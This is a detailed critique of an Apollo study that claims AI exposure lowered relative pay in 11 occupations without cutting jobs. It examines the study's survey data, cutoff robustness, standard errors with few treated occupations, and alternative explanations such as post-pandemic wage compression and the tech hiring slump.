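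The paper also says that OEWS covers only about 77 million of 170 million American workers. The 77 million appears to be a count of people employed at the sampled workplaces, which was 81 million in the 2023 data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses that sample to estimate pay for 144 million jobs, according to its *Survey Methods and Reliability Statement* for 2023. The pay regression covers fewer than half of those jobs. Its 321 occupations had about 57 million jobs in 2022, based on a calculation from the paper's averages.

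None of these mistakes changes β, because the regression uses the Bureau's published averages unchanged. The first can still lead people to misread the result, because anyone who thinks OEWS is an annual survey will also think the 2023 figures describe pay in 2023.

### Comparing one year with another

The survey also changed over the period. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* history, the survey switched to new occupation codes between 2019 and 2021, and the 2019 and 2020 estimates mix old and new codes. The Bureau introduced a new estimation method in 2021. In 2022 it began using the exact wages employers reported, where it had them, instead of sorting private employers' answers into 12 pay bands.

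All of these changes fall within the baseline period, so wages for seven of the eight baseline years (2015 to 2021) were calculated differently from wages for 2023 to 2025. The older estimates also used a different method to update earlier survey responses. For 2015, the Bureau of Labor Statistics used the Employment Cost Index, a separate measure of what employers pay for labor, according to an archived page on its site. The year effects remove any jump that was the same for all occupations, but a new method can easily raise measured pay in one occupation and lower it in another.

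The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since recalculated its estimates for 2015 to 2020 with the 2021 method, according to an archived version of its *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* page. Edlich and Slok do not say whether they used the recalculated or the original figures.

They also do not say how they linked the old occupation codes to the new ones. A complete dataset of 321 occupations over 11 years would have 3,531 observations, but theirs has 3,296. New codes are a likely reason for the 235 missing observations. An occupation whose code first appeared in 2021 would have only two baseline years, both after the start of the pandemic. If several of the 11 high-exposure occupations have codes that new, the exposed group's baseline is much shorter than the stated 2015–2022 period.

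The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* says that pooling three years of data makes the estimates more reliable but "limits the usefulness of OEWS data for time series analysis". *OEWS Wages*, a page from California's Employment Development Department, similarly warns that data covering three years are "less likely to capture year-to-year changes".

This advice still allows some comparisons. Two estimates at least three years apart share no panels, so a large difference between them probably reflects an actual change. But Edlich and Slok need the survey to show a break at one particular date, which is what pooled data show least reliably.

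### What happened to pay between 2022 and 2024?

The paper's appendix also gives the plain changes in real pay and employment from 2022 to 2024 for every occupation, without any regression. For the 11 high-exposure occupations they are:

| Occupation | Change in real pay | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | +3.2% | −14.0% |
| Customer service representatives | +2.6% | −5.3% |
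| Medical records specialists | +2.1% | +0.1% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | +2.1% | +7.8% |
| Financial and investment analysts | −0.2% | +16.9% |
| Wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives (non-technical products) | −1.3% | −0.5% |
| Medical transcriptionists | −1.5% | −11.5% |
| Database architects | −2.7% | +3.7% |
| Software quality assurance analysts and testers | −2.9% | +1.7% |
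| Statistical assistants | −5.4% | −12.1% |
| Computer programmers | −6.1% | −17.2% |

Real pay rose in four of the 11 exposed occupations and fell in seven. The averages that follow are calculated from the appendix and are not reported in the paper. On a simple average, real pay fell by 0.9% in the 11 occupations and rose by 0.4% in all 321. The exposed group was about 1.3 points behind the other 310. That gap is small for these data, because 11 occupations picked at random from the list would typically differ from the overall average by about 1.8 points.

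Employment in the same 11 occupations fell about 4.5 points behind the others over the same two years. That gap could also be chance, but it fits poorly with the paper's message that AI is hitting pay instead of jobs.

The simple average and the pay regression both give every occupation equal weight, so statistical assistants count as much as customer service representatives, who are more than 80 times as numerous. When occupations are weighted by their number of workers, average real pay in the exposed group rose by about 0.8%. Customer service pay accounts for most of the difference between the weighted and simple averages. Close to two-thirds of the 5.8 million workers whom Edlich and Slok describe as affected were in occupations where average real pay rose. The appendix does not give the size of each occupation, so there is no direct counterpart to the weighted figure for the comparison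 group. The weighted figure therefore cannot show whether the typical exposed worker fell behind.

The gap of 1.3 points and the β of 6.7% can both be right because they cover different years. The appendix compares 2022 with 2024, while β compares the average of 2023–2025 with the average of 2015–2022. In both invented histories above, the sudden drop and the steady slide, exposed pay would have been 6.7% further behind in 2024 than in 2022. The actual figure is about a fifth of that. Pooling the panels cannot explain the difference, because both numbers come from the same published estimates.

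The other 5 points or so must have come from before 2022 or after 2024. The earlier period is much more plausible, because exposed occupations could already have lost ground by 2022 compared with their average position since 2015. A slide of 1.2 points a year since 2015 would have put them about 4 points below that average by 2022. If all 5 points had come after 2024, exposed pay would have had to go from 1.3% behind in 2024 to about 18% behind in 2025, which is not believable in a survey that combines three years of answers.

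If β is really the effect of moving from a score of 0 to 1, the implied gap for the 11 occupations is about 3.1%, and the 2022–2024 comparison falls only about 2 percentage points short of that. Missing data for earlier years could also explain some of the difference. But if the 6.7% is what Edlich and Slok say it is, most of that gap probably formed before ChatGPT was released.

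## Does the result survive different choices in the analysis?

To check whether the results depend on their cutoff of 0.5, Edlich and Slok estimated the pay and employment gaps again with cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6. The table also gives the number of occupations that pass each cutoff, counted from the paper's list of scores. Two of the 35 occupations counted at the 0.4 cutoff have scores that round to 0.40, so they may fall just short of it.

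| Cutoff | Occupations | Gap in real pay | Standard error | Gap in employment | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 35 | −1.89% | 0.80 | −2.8% | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | −6.67% | 1.81 | −6.4% | 8.7 |
| 0.6 | 7 | −1.74% | 1.43 | −7.2% | 8.1 |

Edlich and Slok conclude that their findings are "robust to reasonable variation in the exposure cutoff". All three pay estimates are negative, but their size is not robust. Moving the cutoff by 0.1 in either direction removes more than 70% of the pay gap, and at 0.6 the remaining gap is not statistically significant.

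They also write that the 6.7% "sits between these estimates", but it is more than three times as large as either the 1.9% at a cutoff of 0.4 or the 1.7% at 0.6. They take this as a sign that stricter cutoffs pick out harder-hit jobs. If that were so, the gap would be smallest at 0.4 and largest at 0.6, but the estimate at 0.6 is the smallest of the three.

They suggest that the result at 0.6 is not significant because so few occupations score that high. Fewer occupations should make an estimate noisier, but the standard error is smaller at 0.6 than at 0.5. The result lost significance because the gap shrank to about a quarter of its size.

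### If exposure is a yes-or-no variable

If the regression used a yes-or-no variable, as the authors write in their appendix, the whole difference between the estimates at 0.5 and 0.6 comes from four occupations: database architects, financial and investment analysts, software quality assurance testers and statistical assistants. Together they make up 0.4% of the labor force.

A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that their pay fell behind by an average of about 15%. The regression gives each occupation about the same weight, so the gaps add up to about 73 points for all 11 occupations (11 × 6.67) and about 12 points for the seven that score above 0.6 (7 × 1.74). That leaves about 61 points for the other four.

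This is approximate because some occupations lack data for some years and the comparison group at the 0.6 cutoff includes the four occupations themselves, though correcting for that overlap changes the answer by less than half a point. The same method gives an implied gap for the 24 occupations that score between 0.4 and 0.5. The last column of the table shows simple averages from the paper's appendix.

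| Exposure score | Occupations | Implied gap in real pay, compared with jobs below 0.4 | Actual change in real pay, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | 7 | about −2% | +0.2% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 4 | about −15% | −2.8% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 24 | about 0 | +0.3% |
| Below 0.4 | 286 | – | +0.4% |

AI seems an unlikely cause of this pattern. It would have to have lowered pay by 2% in the jobs where people use Claude most, cut it sharply in the next four occupations, and left it steady in the jobs just below them. Those four occupations employ about a ninth of the 5.8 million workers whom Edlich and Slok count as affected, but they would account for more than four-fifths of the measured gap.

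The last column gives this reading some support, because the four occupations had the worst pay growth from 2022 to 2024. But they fell only about 3 points behind in those two years, so the other 12 points would have to come from earlier or later. The study's results by type of work also fit this reading poorly. Under the standard occupation codes, three of the four occupations are professional jobs, as are three of the seven with higher scores. If the gap were 15% for the first three and 2% for the other three, the average would be about 8%, but the study reports a gap of 4.0% for management and professional jobs, with a standard error of 2.1 points.

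### If the regression used the scores themselves

The alternative is that the main regression used each occupation's actual score, as the paper's formula and the blue-collar pay estimate both suggest.

The blue-collar employment estimate is even stranger than the one for pay. It is +2.02 in logarithms and is not statistically significant. It makes more sense as the predicted difference between a score of 0 and a score of 1 than as a gap between two groups, which would mean that employment had grown more than sevenfold in one group relative to the other. No blue-collar job scores above 0.12, so the first reading implies a relative employment gain of about 27% for the highest-scoring job.

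This reading also makes sense of the cutoff results. If pay falls by 6.67% between a score of 0 and a score of 1, the expected gap at any cutoff is 6.67% times the difference between the two groups' average scores. These are calculations from the published list:

- At 0.4, the groups average 0.50 and 0.13, so the expected gap is about 2.5%. The reported gap is 1.9%.
- At 0.5, the expected gap is about 3%. The reported 6.7% would not be a gap between these groups at all.
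- At 0.6, they average 0.67 and 0.16, so the expected gap is about 3.4%. The reported gap is 1.7%.

The reported gaps at 0.4 and 0.6 are both within 1.2 standard errors of the expected ones. Edlich and Slok may have put their main estimate, which used the scores, next to two estimates that compared groups. In that case, the paper contains no group comparison at 0.5. If the four occupations between 0.5 and 0.6 are like their neighbors, such a comparison would give a gap of around 2%.

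The standard errors are weaker evidence. They should normally shrink as more occupations count as exposed, but for both pay and employment they are largest at 0.5. Four extreme occupations could explain this for pay. That explanation is less convincing for employment, because by the same arithmetic the four have an average gap of about 5%, close to the 7% for the other seven.

However, the authors identify −0.0667 in their appendix as the coefficient of the yes-or-no variable. Axios in July, and PYMNTS in its report on Slok's August interview with Bloomberg, also described a comparison of high- and low-exposure groups. But reporters would have taken that description from the paper or its authors, so it adds little evidence.

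Both readings remain inferences without the regression code. Slok's (2026) *AI lowers wages but doesn't cut jobs*, the post that announced the study, links to the paper but mentions no code. There is no sign of a correction or a reply from either author about the inconsistency. The numbers fit the scores better than they fit a yes-or-no variable, so a mistake in the appendix's description seems more likely than a 15% collapse in four small occupations.

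The average affected worker has lost about 3% relative to others, roughly half the 6.7% figure, whether the regression treated exposure as a yes-or-no variable or used the scores. If exposure was a yes-or-no variable, most of the 5.8 million workers are in occupations with a gap of about 2%, and the average across all of them, weighted by headcount, is a little over 3%. If the regression used the scores, the gap for the 11 occupations is also about 3%.

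The estimate of $28 billion in lost income has the same problem, because it applies the full 6.7% to everyone in the 11 occupations. If the regression used the scores, the loss relative to other workers would be closer to $14 billion.

### Which groups lost most?

The claim that low earners lose most depends on separate regressions for four pay groups. In their text, Edlich and Slok mistakenly give a gap of 5.4% for the second quartile, probably because they read the wrong bar of their summary chart. The chart shows no significant gap for that quartile, and its significant 5.4% gap appears to belong to medium-sized occupations.

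The gap for the highest-paid quartile is 2.8%, which is not significant. The 95% range runs from a loss of about 8% to a gain of about 3%, so it includes both zero and the 6.7% headline figure. The Next Web misread this result as "none at the top". Edlich and Slok suggest that high earners may be better placed to absorb AI or benefit from it, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether high earners fared any differently from the rest.

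The quartiles should be about equal in size, but the lowest-paid one has 559 observations and the highest-paid one has 1,190. Perhaps the authors set the pay boundaries using all 800 or so occupations before dropping those without a score. The 11 high-exposure occupations average fewer than three per quartile, and the paper does not show how they are distributed.

The results by type of work have similar problems. The 24.3% gap for service jobs comes from 239 observations, or about 22 occupations over 11 years. Only medical transcriptionists count as high-exposure. Using the scores instead of a yes-or-no variable would hardly help, because no other service job scores above 0.19. Transcriptionists account for more than four-fifths of the variation in scores within the group, by a calculation from the published list. The estimate therefore mostly reflects one small occupation, whose real pay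 fell 1.5% between 2022 and 2024, while pay in the other service jobs on the list rose by about 2% on average.

Edlich and Slok also divided occupations into thirds by size. They found the largest pay gap, 11.3%, in the smallest occupations and apparently no significant gap in the largest. They suggest that large occupations involve a wider variety of tasks, which could reduce the effect on pay. But customer service representatives and wholesale sales representatives, which are certainly among the largest occupations, make up about two-thirds of the 5.8 million workers they describe as "bearing some wage costs of AI adoption." If the size results are right, most of these workers are in the group where the study found no clear pay gap.

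The same tables show two job losses that neither the abstract nor the text mentions. Relative employment fell by about 41% in the second pay quartile (a coefficient of −0.53) and by about 27% in service jobs (−0.32), and both results are significant at the 5% level. These estimates are no more believable than the 24.3% fall in service workers' relative pay, but they come from the same regressions. Anyone who accepts that AI caused that fall in pay should also accept that it cut service workers' relative employment by a similar amount, which would contradict the paper's main message.

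### Too few exposed occupations for the usual standard errors

Ben Zipperer objected that the study's sample is too small to be convincing, according to 凤凰网's summary. The sample has 3,296 observations but only 11 occupations with high exposure to AI. The standard errors that Edlich and Slok use can be far too small when so few groups receive the treatment, in this case high exposure.

They cluster their standard errors by occupation to allow for the fact that an occupation with unusually low pay one year will probably have low pay the next year too. They estimate how noisy pay is from the residuals, the part of each occupation's pay that the regression does not explain.

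Suppose only one occupation is exposed, and its pay drops by 5% after 2022 because two big employers close. The regression sets β to −5%, so the whole drop is counted as an effect of AI. Because β matches the drop exactly, the occupation's residuals after 2022 average zero, and the formula picks up almost no noise in the one occupation that determines the answer. With more exposed occupations, β can match only their average, so the differences between them show some of the noise.

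MacKinnon and Webb (2020), in *Randomization Inference for Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters*, explain that with one treated group the standard error is often too small by a factor of five or more. Conley and Taber (2011), in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, used simulated data, where they knew the true effect, to measure how often a test wrongly rejects it. A sound test at the 5% level should reject the true effect in 5% of trials. With clustered standard errors and about 100 groups in total, the test rejected it in 84% of trials with one treated group, 36% with two, 16% with five and 9.5% with ten. The test worked well with 40 treated groups.

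Having only 11 occupations above the cutoff is probably a mild problem for the headline estimate. Conley and Taber's analysis of ten states that introduced scholarships for students with good grades is a useful comparison. With clustered standard errors, the estimated increase in college attendance ranged from 2.8 to 7.4 percentage points. With a method designed for few treated groups, the range was 1.2 to 9.3 points, about 1.8 times as wide but still above zero. If the 95% range around the 6.7% widened by the same factor, it would run from about 0.4% to 13%, barely excluding zero. If the regression used the scores, all 321 occupations help to determine β, so the small number above the cutoff matters less.

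The results for separate groups are much more vulnerable. When Conley and Taber looked at Georgia's scholarship alone, the range widened from 5.8–9.7 points to between −1.0 and 20.7, and a highly significant effect became insignificant. The service result also depends on a single treated unit. If its standard error of 3.6 is too small by a factor of five, the true error is about 18 and the 24.3% gap is no longer significant. The 10.7% for the lowest-paid quartile could have a milder version of the same problem if only two or three of the 11 occupations are in that quartile.

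### What better tests would involve

Randomization inference avoids the faulty formula by asking how often a gap as large as the reported one appears when AI has nothing to do with it. For the Apollo data it would work like this:

1. Estimate β for the 11 high-exposure occupations as before.
2. Draw 11 occupations at random from the 321, treat them as if they were the exposed ones, and estimate β again.
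3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Count how often the random draws give a β at least as far from zero as the real one. If that happens in fewer than 5% of draws, the result is significant at the 5% level.

The published appendix allows only a rough version of the test, for 2022 to 2024. About half of all random draws would produce a gap at least as large as the actual 1.3 points. The 6.7% figure might well pass the test, but checking that requires the yearly data.

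The service estimate could not pass the test at the 1% level, which is the significance level Edlich and Slok report for the 24.3%. With about 22 occupations, there are only about 22 ways to choose one, so even the most extreme result possible would have a probability of about 1 in 22, or 4.5%. The appendix also shows a more extreme case than transcriptionists: real pay for occupational therapy aides fell 9.5%.

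Randomization inference assumes above all that pay in the exposed occupations is about as noisy as in the others. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (2022), a review of recent methods, calls this a strong assumption that often fails when groups differ in size. Occupations differ enormously in size. The appendix shows real pay falling by 52% for radio announcers and rising by 33% for fashion designers between 2022 and 2024. Changes that large would be very unlikely in an occupation with millions of workers, such as customer service representatives. MacKinnon and Webb found that comparing t-statistics (each estimate divided by its standard error) usually works better than comparing the estimates themselves, though it is more likely to miss real effects.

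The test also assumes that any 11 occupations were equally likely to be the exposed ones, which is false here. Three of the 11 are computer jobs, and a bad year for the technology industry would affect all three at once. Clustering by occupation doesn't account for such links either. A fairer test would draw random sets with the same mix of computer, clerical and other jobs as the real 11. MacKinnon and Webb similarly advise researchers to use what they know about which groups could have received the treatment.

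The other common remedy is a wild bootstrap. The researcher estimates the regression assuming that AI had no effect, then flips the signs of all the residuals for some randomly chosen occupations. This creates an artificial dataset with realistic noise and no AI effect. The researcher repeats the flipping many times and checks how often the artificial data produce a t-statistic as extreme as the real one.

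This method would suit the main estimate but not the service group. In MacKinnon and Webb's simulations, it failed with one or two treated groups: one version almost never found an effect, and another found far too many. With four or more treated groups, the version described here usually did better than randomization inference based on the estimates. The chart of yearly pay gaps in the Apollo paper's appendix would need a similar correction, and *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (2023) sets out one for such charts.

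### The choices left untested

Edlich and Slok varied only the cutoff. They did not drop the 11 occupations one at a time, which would have shown whether the result depended on a few of them. They also ran the pay regression only with Anthropic's exposure score. They had four other scores for most occupations but used them just for descriptive comparisons.

The choice of exposure measure can change the result. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes a study of unemployment in which Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the think tank the Economic Innovation Group, tried five measures. With three of them, including their preferred one, they found no detectable difference between more and less exposed workers. With the other two, they found a small difference of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. If they had reported only one of those two, readers could not have known that the result depended on the measure.

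## Could something other than AI explain the gap?

Any other explanation has to account for a difference between occupations, because the year effects in Edlich and Slok's regression remove shocks common to all of them. But several shocks after 2020 hit some jobs much harder than others.

### Raises for low-paid workers after the pandemic

When the economy reopened in 2021, employers had to compete for staff in jobs that had long paid badly. Pay surged in food service and childcare, according to a report by the job site Indeed cited in Fortune (2025). In *The Unexpected Compression*, Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) measured the compression, or narrowing of the gap between high and low pay, across the whole workforce. The 10th-percentile wage (a tenth of workers earn less) rose 7.8% in real terms between January 2020 and June 2023. From mid-2020 it kept pace with inflation, while real pay fell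 by about 6 points in the middle of the distribution and 8 points near the top. The gap narrowed more in states where employers had more trouble finding workers, and the narrowing came entirely from people who changed jobs.

Low-paid, in-person jobs use little AI, so the Apollo study puts them in the comparison group. A jump in their pay makes pay growth in the 11 exposed occupations look relatively weak, even if AI has not affected it. The timing also fits, because pay in the lower half of the distribution was still growing by more than 7% a year, before inflation, in late 2022 and early 2023 (Cleveland Fed, 2026). The pay survey's 2022 estimates stop at May 2022, so those raises first appear in the estimates for 2023 and later, where Edlich and Slok look for an effect of AI.

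Low-paid workers have kept most of what they gained. Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted* uses data to November 2025 and finds the narrowing of pay differences largely intact, even after adjusting for changes in workers' age, education and gender. But wage growth for the lowest-paid has stalled. EPI's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* puts real wage growth from 2019 to 2024 at 2.4% a year at the 10th percentile and 0.9% at the median. In 2025, wages fell 0.3% at the 10th percentile and rose 0.8% at the median. By those figures, low-paid workers' wages grew about 8 percentage points more than the median over the five years to 2024, then about one point less in 2025.

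In a blog post that Fortune (2025) quoted in November 2025, Slok wrote that lower-income households had faster wage growth before and during the pandemic and had since fallen behind. O'Trakoun (2026), in *Rising Inequality at the Bottom*, dates the reversal to 2023. The writer Dror Poleg calculated from official survey data that in June 2026 raises were still smaller for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, at 3.5%, than for the highest-paid quarter, at 4.0%. The reversal may be ending, since CBS News published *How lower-paid workers are getting their biggest pay raise in years* in September. Some measures also exaggerate the reversal. The Chicago Fed found that a 2023 change in how the household survey records very high earnings made top pay appear to grow much faster than it did, although this does not affect O'Trakoun's comparison of the bottom with the median.

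From 2023 to 2025, low-paid workers were still well ahead of their position in the baseline years. That lead matters more for the Apollo estimate than the slowdown does.

Still, the post-pandemic raises are probably too small to explain the whole 6.7%. The lowest-paid quartile supplies 17% of the study's observations. If pay in all those jobs had risen 8% relative to other jobs, the comparison group's average would be only about 1.4 points higher. Many of the jobs most likely to have had large raises, such as waiters, bartenders and dishwashers, are not in the sample. The study also reports the gap within each pay quartile, which compares jobs only with others at roughly the same pay. Weighted by observations, those four gaps average about 5%, compared with 6.7% for all jobs together, which suggests the raises had a similar effect.

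The raises may better explain why the gap is widest among low earners. In the lowest quartile, any exposed office job is compared with cooks and childcare workers, whose pay rose most. That would produce a large gap at the bottom even without AI. The gap within sales and office work is harder to explain this way, because that comparison includes no cooks or childcare workers and the gap is still 7.3%, with a standard error of 3.4.

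Office workers may also have received remote work in place of larger raises. Autor and colleagues cite survey evidence that workers value working from home at about 8% of their pay, and that employers offered it after 2020 partly to hold down raises. Most of the 11 exposed occupations are desk jobs. If their employers made this trade, wages would lag even without AI, and the workers might not feel any worse off. But much of the shift to remote work happened in 2020 and 2021, so the baseline already includes part of it.

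State-level pay data would help separate the effects of the pandemic from those of AI. If competition for low-paid workers caused the gap, it should be widest in the states where employers had the worst staff shortages in 2021 and 2022. There is no obvious reason why an effect of AI would follow that pattern.

### The technology hiring boom and bust

Technology companies hired heavily in 2021, when borrowing was cheap, and cut back after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Like the raises for low-paid workers, nearly all of this downturn falls in the years that Edlich and Slok assign to AI.

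The economist Jed Kolko's 2026 review for Brookings, *Research on AI and the Labor Market Is Still in the First Inning*, describes a study of job postings by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet. They found that postings fell more in AI-exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better than language models do. Morgan Frank and colleagues found much the same in "AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT".

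Both studies measure demand for workers, not pay. But workers with fewer outside offers have less leverage to ask for a raise, so weak pay growth in 2023 and 2024 is roughly what we would expect after a hiring slump in 2022.

Companies' own explanations are little help. Kolko points out that it is less embarrassing for a chief executive to blame AI for a hiring freeze than to admit to over-hiring. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has complained of "AI washing", in which firms blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

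The Apollo paper's appendix makes a rough check possible. The averages below are calculated from its list of occupations and count each occupation equally.

| Occupations | Number | Average change in real pay, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High-exposure computer jobs | 3 | −3.9% |
| Other computer jobs | 12 | −1.0% |
| Other high-exposure jobs | 8 | +0.2% |
| All remaining jobs | 298 | +0.5% |

Pay lagged across computer work, including the computer jobs the study counts as low-exposure. Outside computing, pay growth in the exposed occupations was only about 0.3 percentage points behind, compared with 1.3 points when computer jobs are included. Pay for customer service representatives, by far the largest exposed group, rose 2.6%, close to the 2.9% average for low-exposure office jobs.

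An industry slump would produce this pattern, but AI could too. The three exposed computer jobs did worse than the other 12, and some of those 12, especially software developers, also use AI heavily. With so few occupations, the difference could also be chance, so Ben Zipperer's complaint that the sample is too small, reported by 凤凰网, applies especially here.

The slump alone cannot explain the full 6.7%. Pay in the three computer jobs would have had to fall about 24% behind to produce that average across all 11. A more plausible 5% shortfall in those jobs would contribute about 1.4 points. Those jobs also account for only a tenth of the 5.8 million workers Edlich and Slok count as affected.

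Comparing the same job across industries would be a better test. Programmers also work for hospitals, banks and state governments, most of which did not over-hire in 2021. If pay for those programmers fell behind as much as pay for programmers at technology companies, over-hiring would be a poor explanation.

### Data center construction

The AI boom may be raising construction workers' pay by increasing demand for new buildings. This could widen the gap, as Axios suggested, but the sample has too few building trades for it to matter much.

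Without electricians, the comparison group has seven construction occupations and one for heating and cooling installers. Real pay in the seven rose by a simple average of 1.2% between 2022 and 2024, a little more than in the rest of the list. It rose 3.0% for construction laborers and fell 0.1% for plumbers.

If data centers had raised pay by 10% in all eight occupations, the average for the comparison group would have risen by about a quarter of a percentage point, because the group includes 310 occupations. Edlich and Slok could settle this by rerunning the regression without these eight jobs, and the result would almost certainly change very little.

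### A different mix of workers

Average pay in an occupation can also change when no individual worker's pay does. In a hypothetical occupation with 80 senior workers earning $100,000 and 20 juniors earning $50,000, the average is $90,000. If employers stop hiring and half the juniors leave, the average rises to about $94,400. If instead the share of juniors rises from 20% to 32%, the average falls by 6.7%, to $84,000.

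In the spring of 2020, for example, as the pandemic hit, measured real hourly pay jumped by about 10 points at the bottom, middle and top of the distribution. Autor and colleagues show that much of this happened because low-wage workers lost their jobs and dropped out of the figures.

Changes in the mix of workers could also have affected average pay in the exposed occupations. Some evidence suggests that firms are hiring fewer young people into them, which would raise average pay and hide part of any actual loss. Moving routine work overseas would have a similar effect if the American jobs lost are the lower-paid ones. Hiring remote staff in places with lower wages would pull the average down.

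In some of the appendix's examples, low-paid workers appear to have left the occupation. Average real pay for data entry keyers rose between 2022 and 2024 while their numbers shrank. Switchboard operators, who are in the comparison group, lost 24.7% of their jobs while their average pay rose 5.4%. For computer programmers, jobs and average pay both fell, possibly because employers now call their better-paid programmers software developers, an occupation that grew 7.8% over the same two years. That would lower programmers' average pay without anyone taking a pay cut, but there is no direct evidence that this happened.

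A change in the mix of workers is only partly an alternative explanation to AI. If AI is the reason firms hire fewer juniors, the resulting change in average pay is an effect of AI. But this would differ from the effect Edlich and Slok describe, in which employers pay people less than they otherwise would for the same job.

According to 凤凰网's summary, CNBC also said that job cuts in well-paid industries such as technology, combined with hiring in hotels, restaurants and health care, lower the national average wage. This shift does not affect the Apollo regression, because it compares pay within each occupation regardless of how many people work there.

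Following the same people over time would show what happened to individual raises. The Atlanta Fed's *Wage Growth Tracker* (2026) does this for the whole country by matching people's answers to the household survey a year apart. In August 2026, typical wage growth was 3.6% for people who stayed in their jobs and 5.0% for those who switched. Each month the survey asks only about a quarter of its 60,000 households about earnings, which is far too few to follow statistical assistants or database architects separately. But the 11 occupations together employ about 4% of workers, so several years of data could give a usable estimate for the group, though payroll records would be better.

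### Why the regression has no other controls

Edlich and Slok left out controls that vary over time because AI could have changed them too. Economists call such a variable a "bad control", and the share of junior workers is an example. Adding it to the regression would deal with the worker-mix problem but would also remove any effect AI has on pay through junior hiring.

The argument is much weaker against the pandemic and the technology slump as explanations. A researcher can control for things that were fixed before ChatGPT existed, such as an occupation's pay in 2019, how easily people can do it from home, or how many of its workers were at technology companies, and let the influence of each vary from year to year. None of these would be a bad control, because AI cannot have changed them. The occupation effects are not a substitute, because they allow for cooks earning less than analysts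 but not for cooks getting bigger raises after 2020.

Such controls might leave little variation from which to estimate an effect of AI, because the jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones where people use AI. The standard error could then be much larger than the 1.8 on the 6.7% estimate, which would more fairly reflect how hard it is to separate the effect of AI from that of remote work.

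The paper's caveat about the aftermath of the pandemic covers the raises for low-paid workers and probably the technology slump, but the paper does not estimate how much of the gap either could explain. Kolko's review lists pandemic over-hiring, suitability for remote work, exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers among the differences between occupations that can be mistaken for effects of AI. The paper does not test any of these.

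### When other workers' pay goes up

Zipperer's other objection applies even if AI caused the entire gap. If AI makes software cheaper to develop, companies can spend more elsewhere, and the people they hire there may earn more. As 凤凰网 summarizes the argument, exposed workers would then look worse off partly because others were doing better.

The money may also stay in software. Bessen (2026) reports in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that developer employment has reached record levels after three years of AI use. Because developers are in the comparison group, any raises they get from demand for their work also widen the measured gap.

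Zipperer works for the Economic Policy Institute (EPI). EPI's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to policies that weakened workers' bargaining position, and little of it to technology. His point about the comparison does not depend on that view. It follows from arithmetic, as three invented cases show. The last column assumes that exposed workers are 4% of the workforce and earn average pay.

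| AI's effect on exposed workers' pay | AI's effect on other workers' pay | Measured gap | AI's effect on average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6.7% | 0 | −6.7% | −0.3% |
| 0 | +6.7% | −6.7% | +6.4% |
| −10.0% | −3.3% | −6.7% | −3.6% |

Edlich and Slok's regression would produce the same result in all three cases, so it cannot show whether AI has raised or lowered pay overall, however good the exposure scores and pay data are.

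The second case is a far-fetched explanation of the past three years. If employers had taken the study's $28 billion a year from exposed workers and paid all of it to the other 139 million, each would have received about $200, or roughly 0.3% of average pay. Savings from cheaper software could be larger than that, and they could go mostly to a few occupations. But raising everyone else's pay by several percent would take enormous savings, so Zipperer's argument probably explains a small part of the gap. The argument is a bigger problem for the $28 billion estimate, which Edlich and Slok present as income lost because of AI. To know how much labor income AI has cost, they would also need to know how it affected pay in the comparison group.

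## How could AI lower pay without cutting jobs?

Even if AI caused part of the pay gap, Edlich and Slok's explanation that employers keep the gains is incomplete, because it leaves out what stops rival employers from bidding pay up. In a competitive job market, a financial analyst who gets more done with AI is worth more to every bank, so a bank that refused a raise would risk losing the analyst to a rival. Labor economics offers at least four explanations of how pay could fall behind, and they imply different changes in the number of jobs and in quits (workers leaving voluntarily).

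### Falling demand for the work

When AI does some of an occupation's tasks, employers need fewer hours of human work for the same output. Whether pay or headcount then falls depends on how readily workers leave. Workers with few alternatives stay and accept smaller raises, while those who can easily find other jobs leave, so employers have to keep pay close to what those jobs offer.

In a hypothetical example, AI leads employers to want 10% fewer workers at the current wage. They would employ 1% more workers for every 1% that pay falls.

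| Workers who leave the occupation for each 1% fall in pay | Change in pay | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | −8% | −2% |
| 1% | −5% | −5% |
| 4% | −2% | −8% |

The Apollo estimates, −6.7% for pay and −6.4% for jobs, look most like the middle row. But the jobs estimate is imprecise enough to fit anything from workers who never leave to workers who leave almost as readily as those in the last row.

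Pay would probably weaken first, because few people can change occupation within a year and employers can lower real pay simply by giving raises below inflation. Later, as older workers retire and fewer young people train for the job, headcount would probably shrink and pay would recover somewhat. If this is happening, job losses could still follow the pay gap. But demand for the workers may not fall at all if AI makes a service so much cheaper that customers buy more of it.

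There is some direct evidence that firms are buying less labor and more AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses spending records for thousands of businesses from Ramp, the expense management company where Stevens works. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of all spending that went to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the businesses that bought freelance work in the spring of 2022 bought none in the spring of 2025.

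To separate AI from other causes, Stevens compared firms by how much they relied on freelancers before ChatGPT, and found that the most reliant firms changed the most afterward. Firms that had put at least 75% of their spending through the marketplaces cut that share by 15 percentage points more than the least reliant firms, and raised AI's share by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that these firms spent 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance work. (Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about 5 cents, which fits better with the 20- to 25-fold saving the paper also reports.) For firms that had spent 50% to 75% on freelancers, Stevens's estimate was 30 cents.

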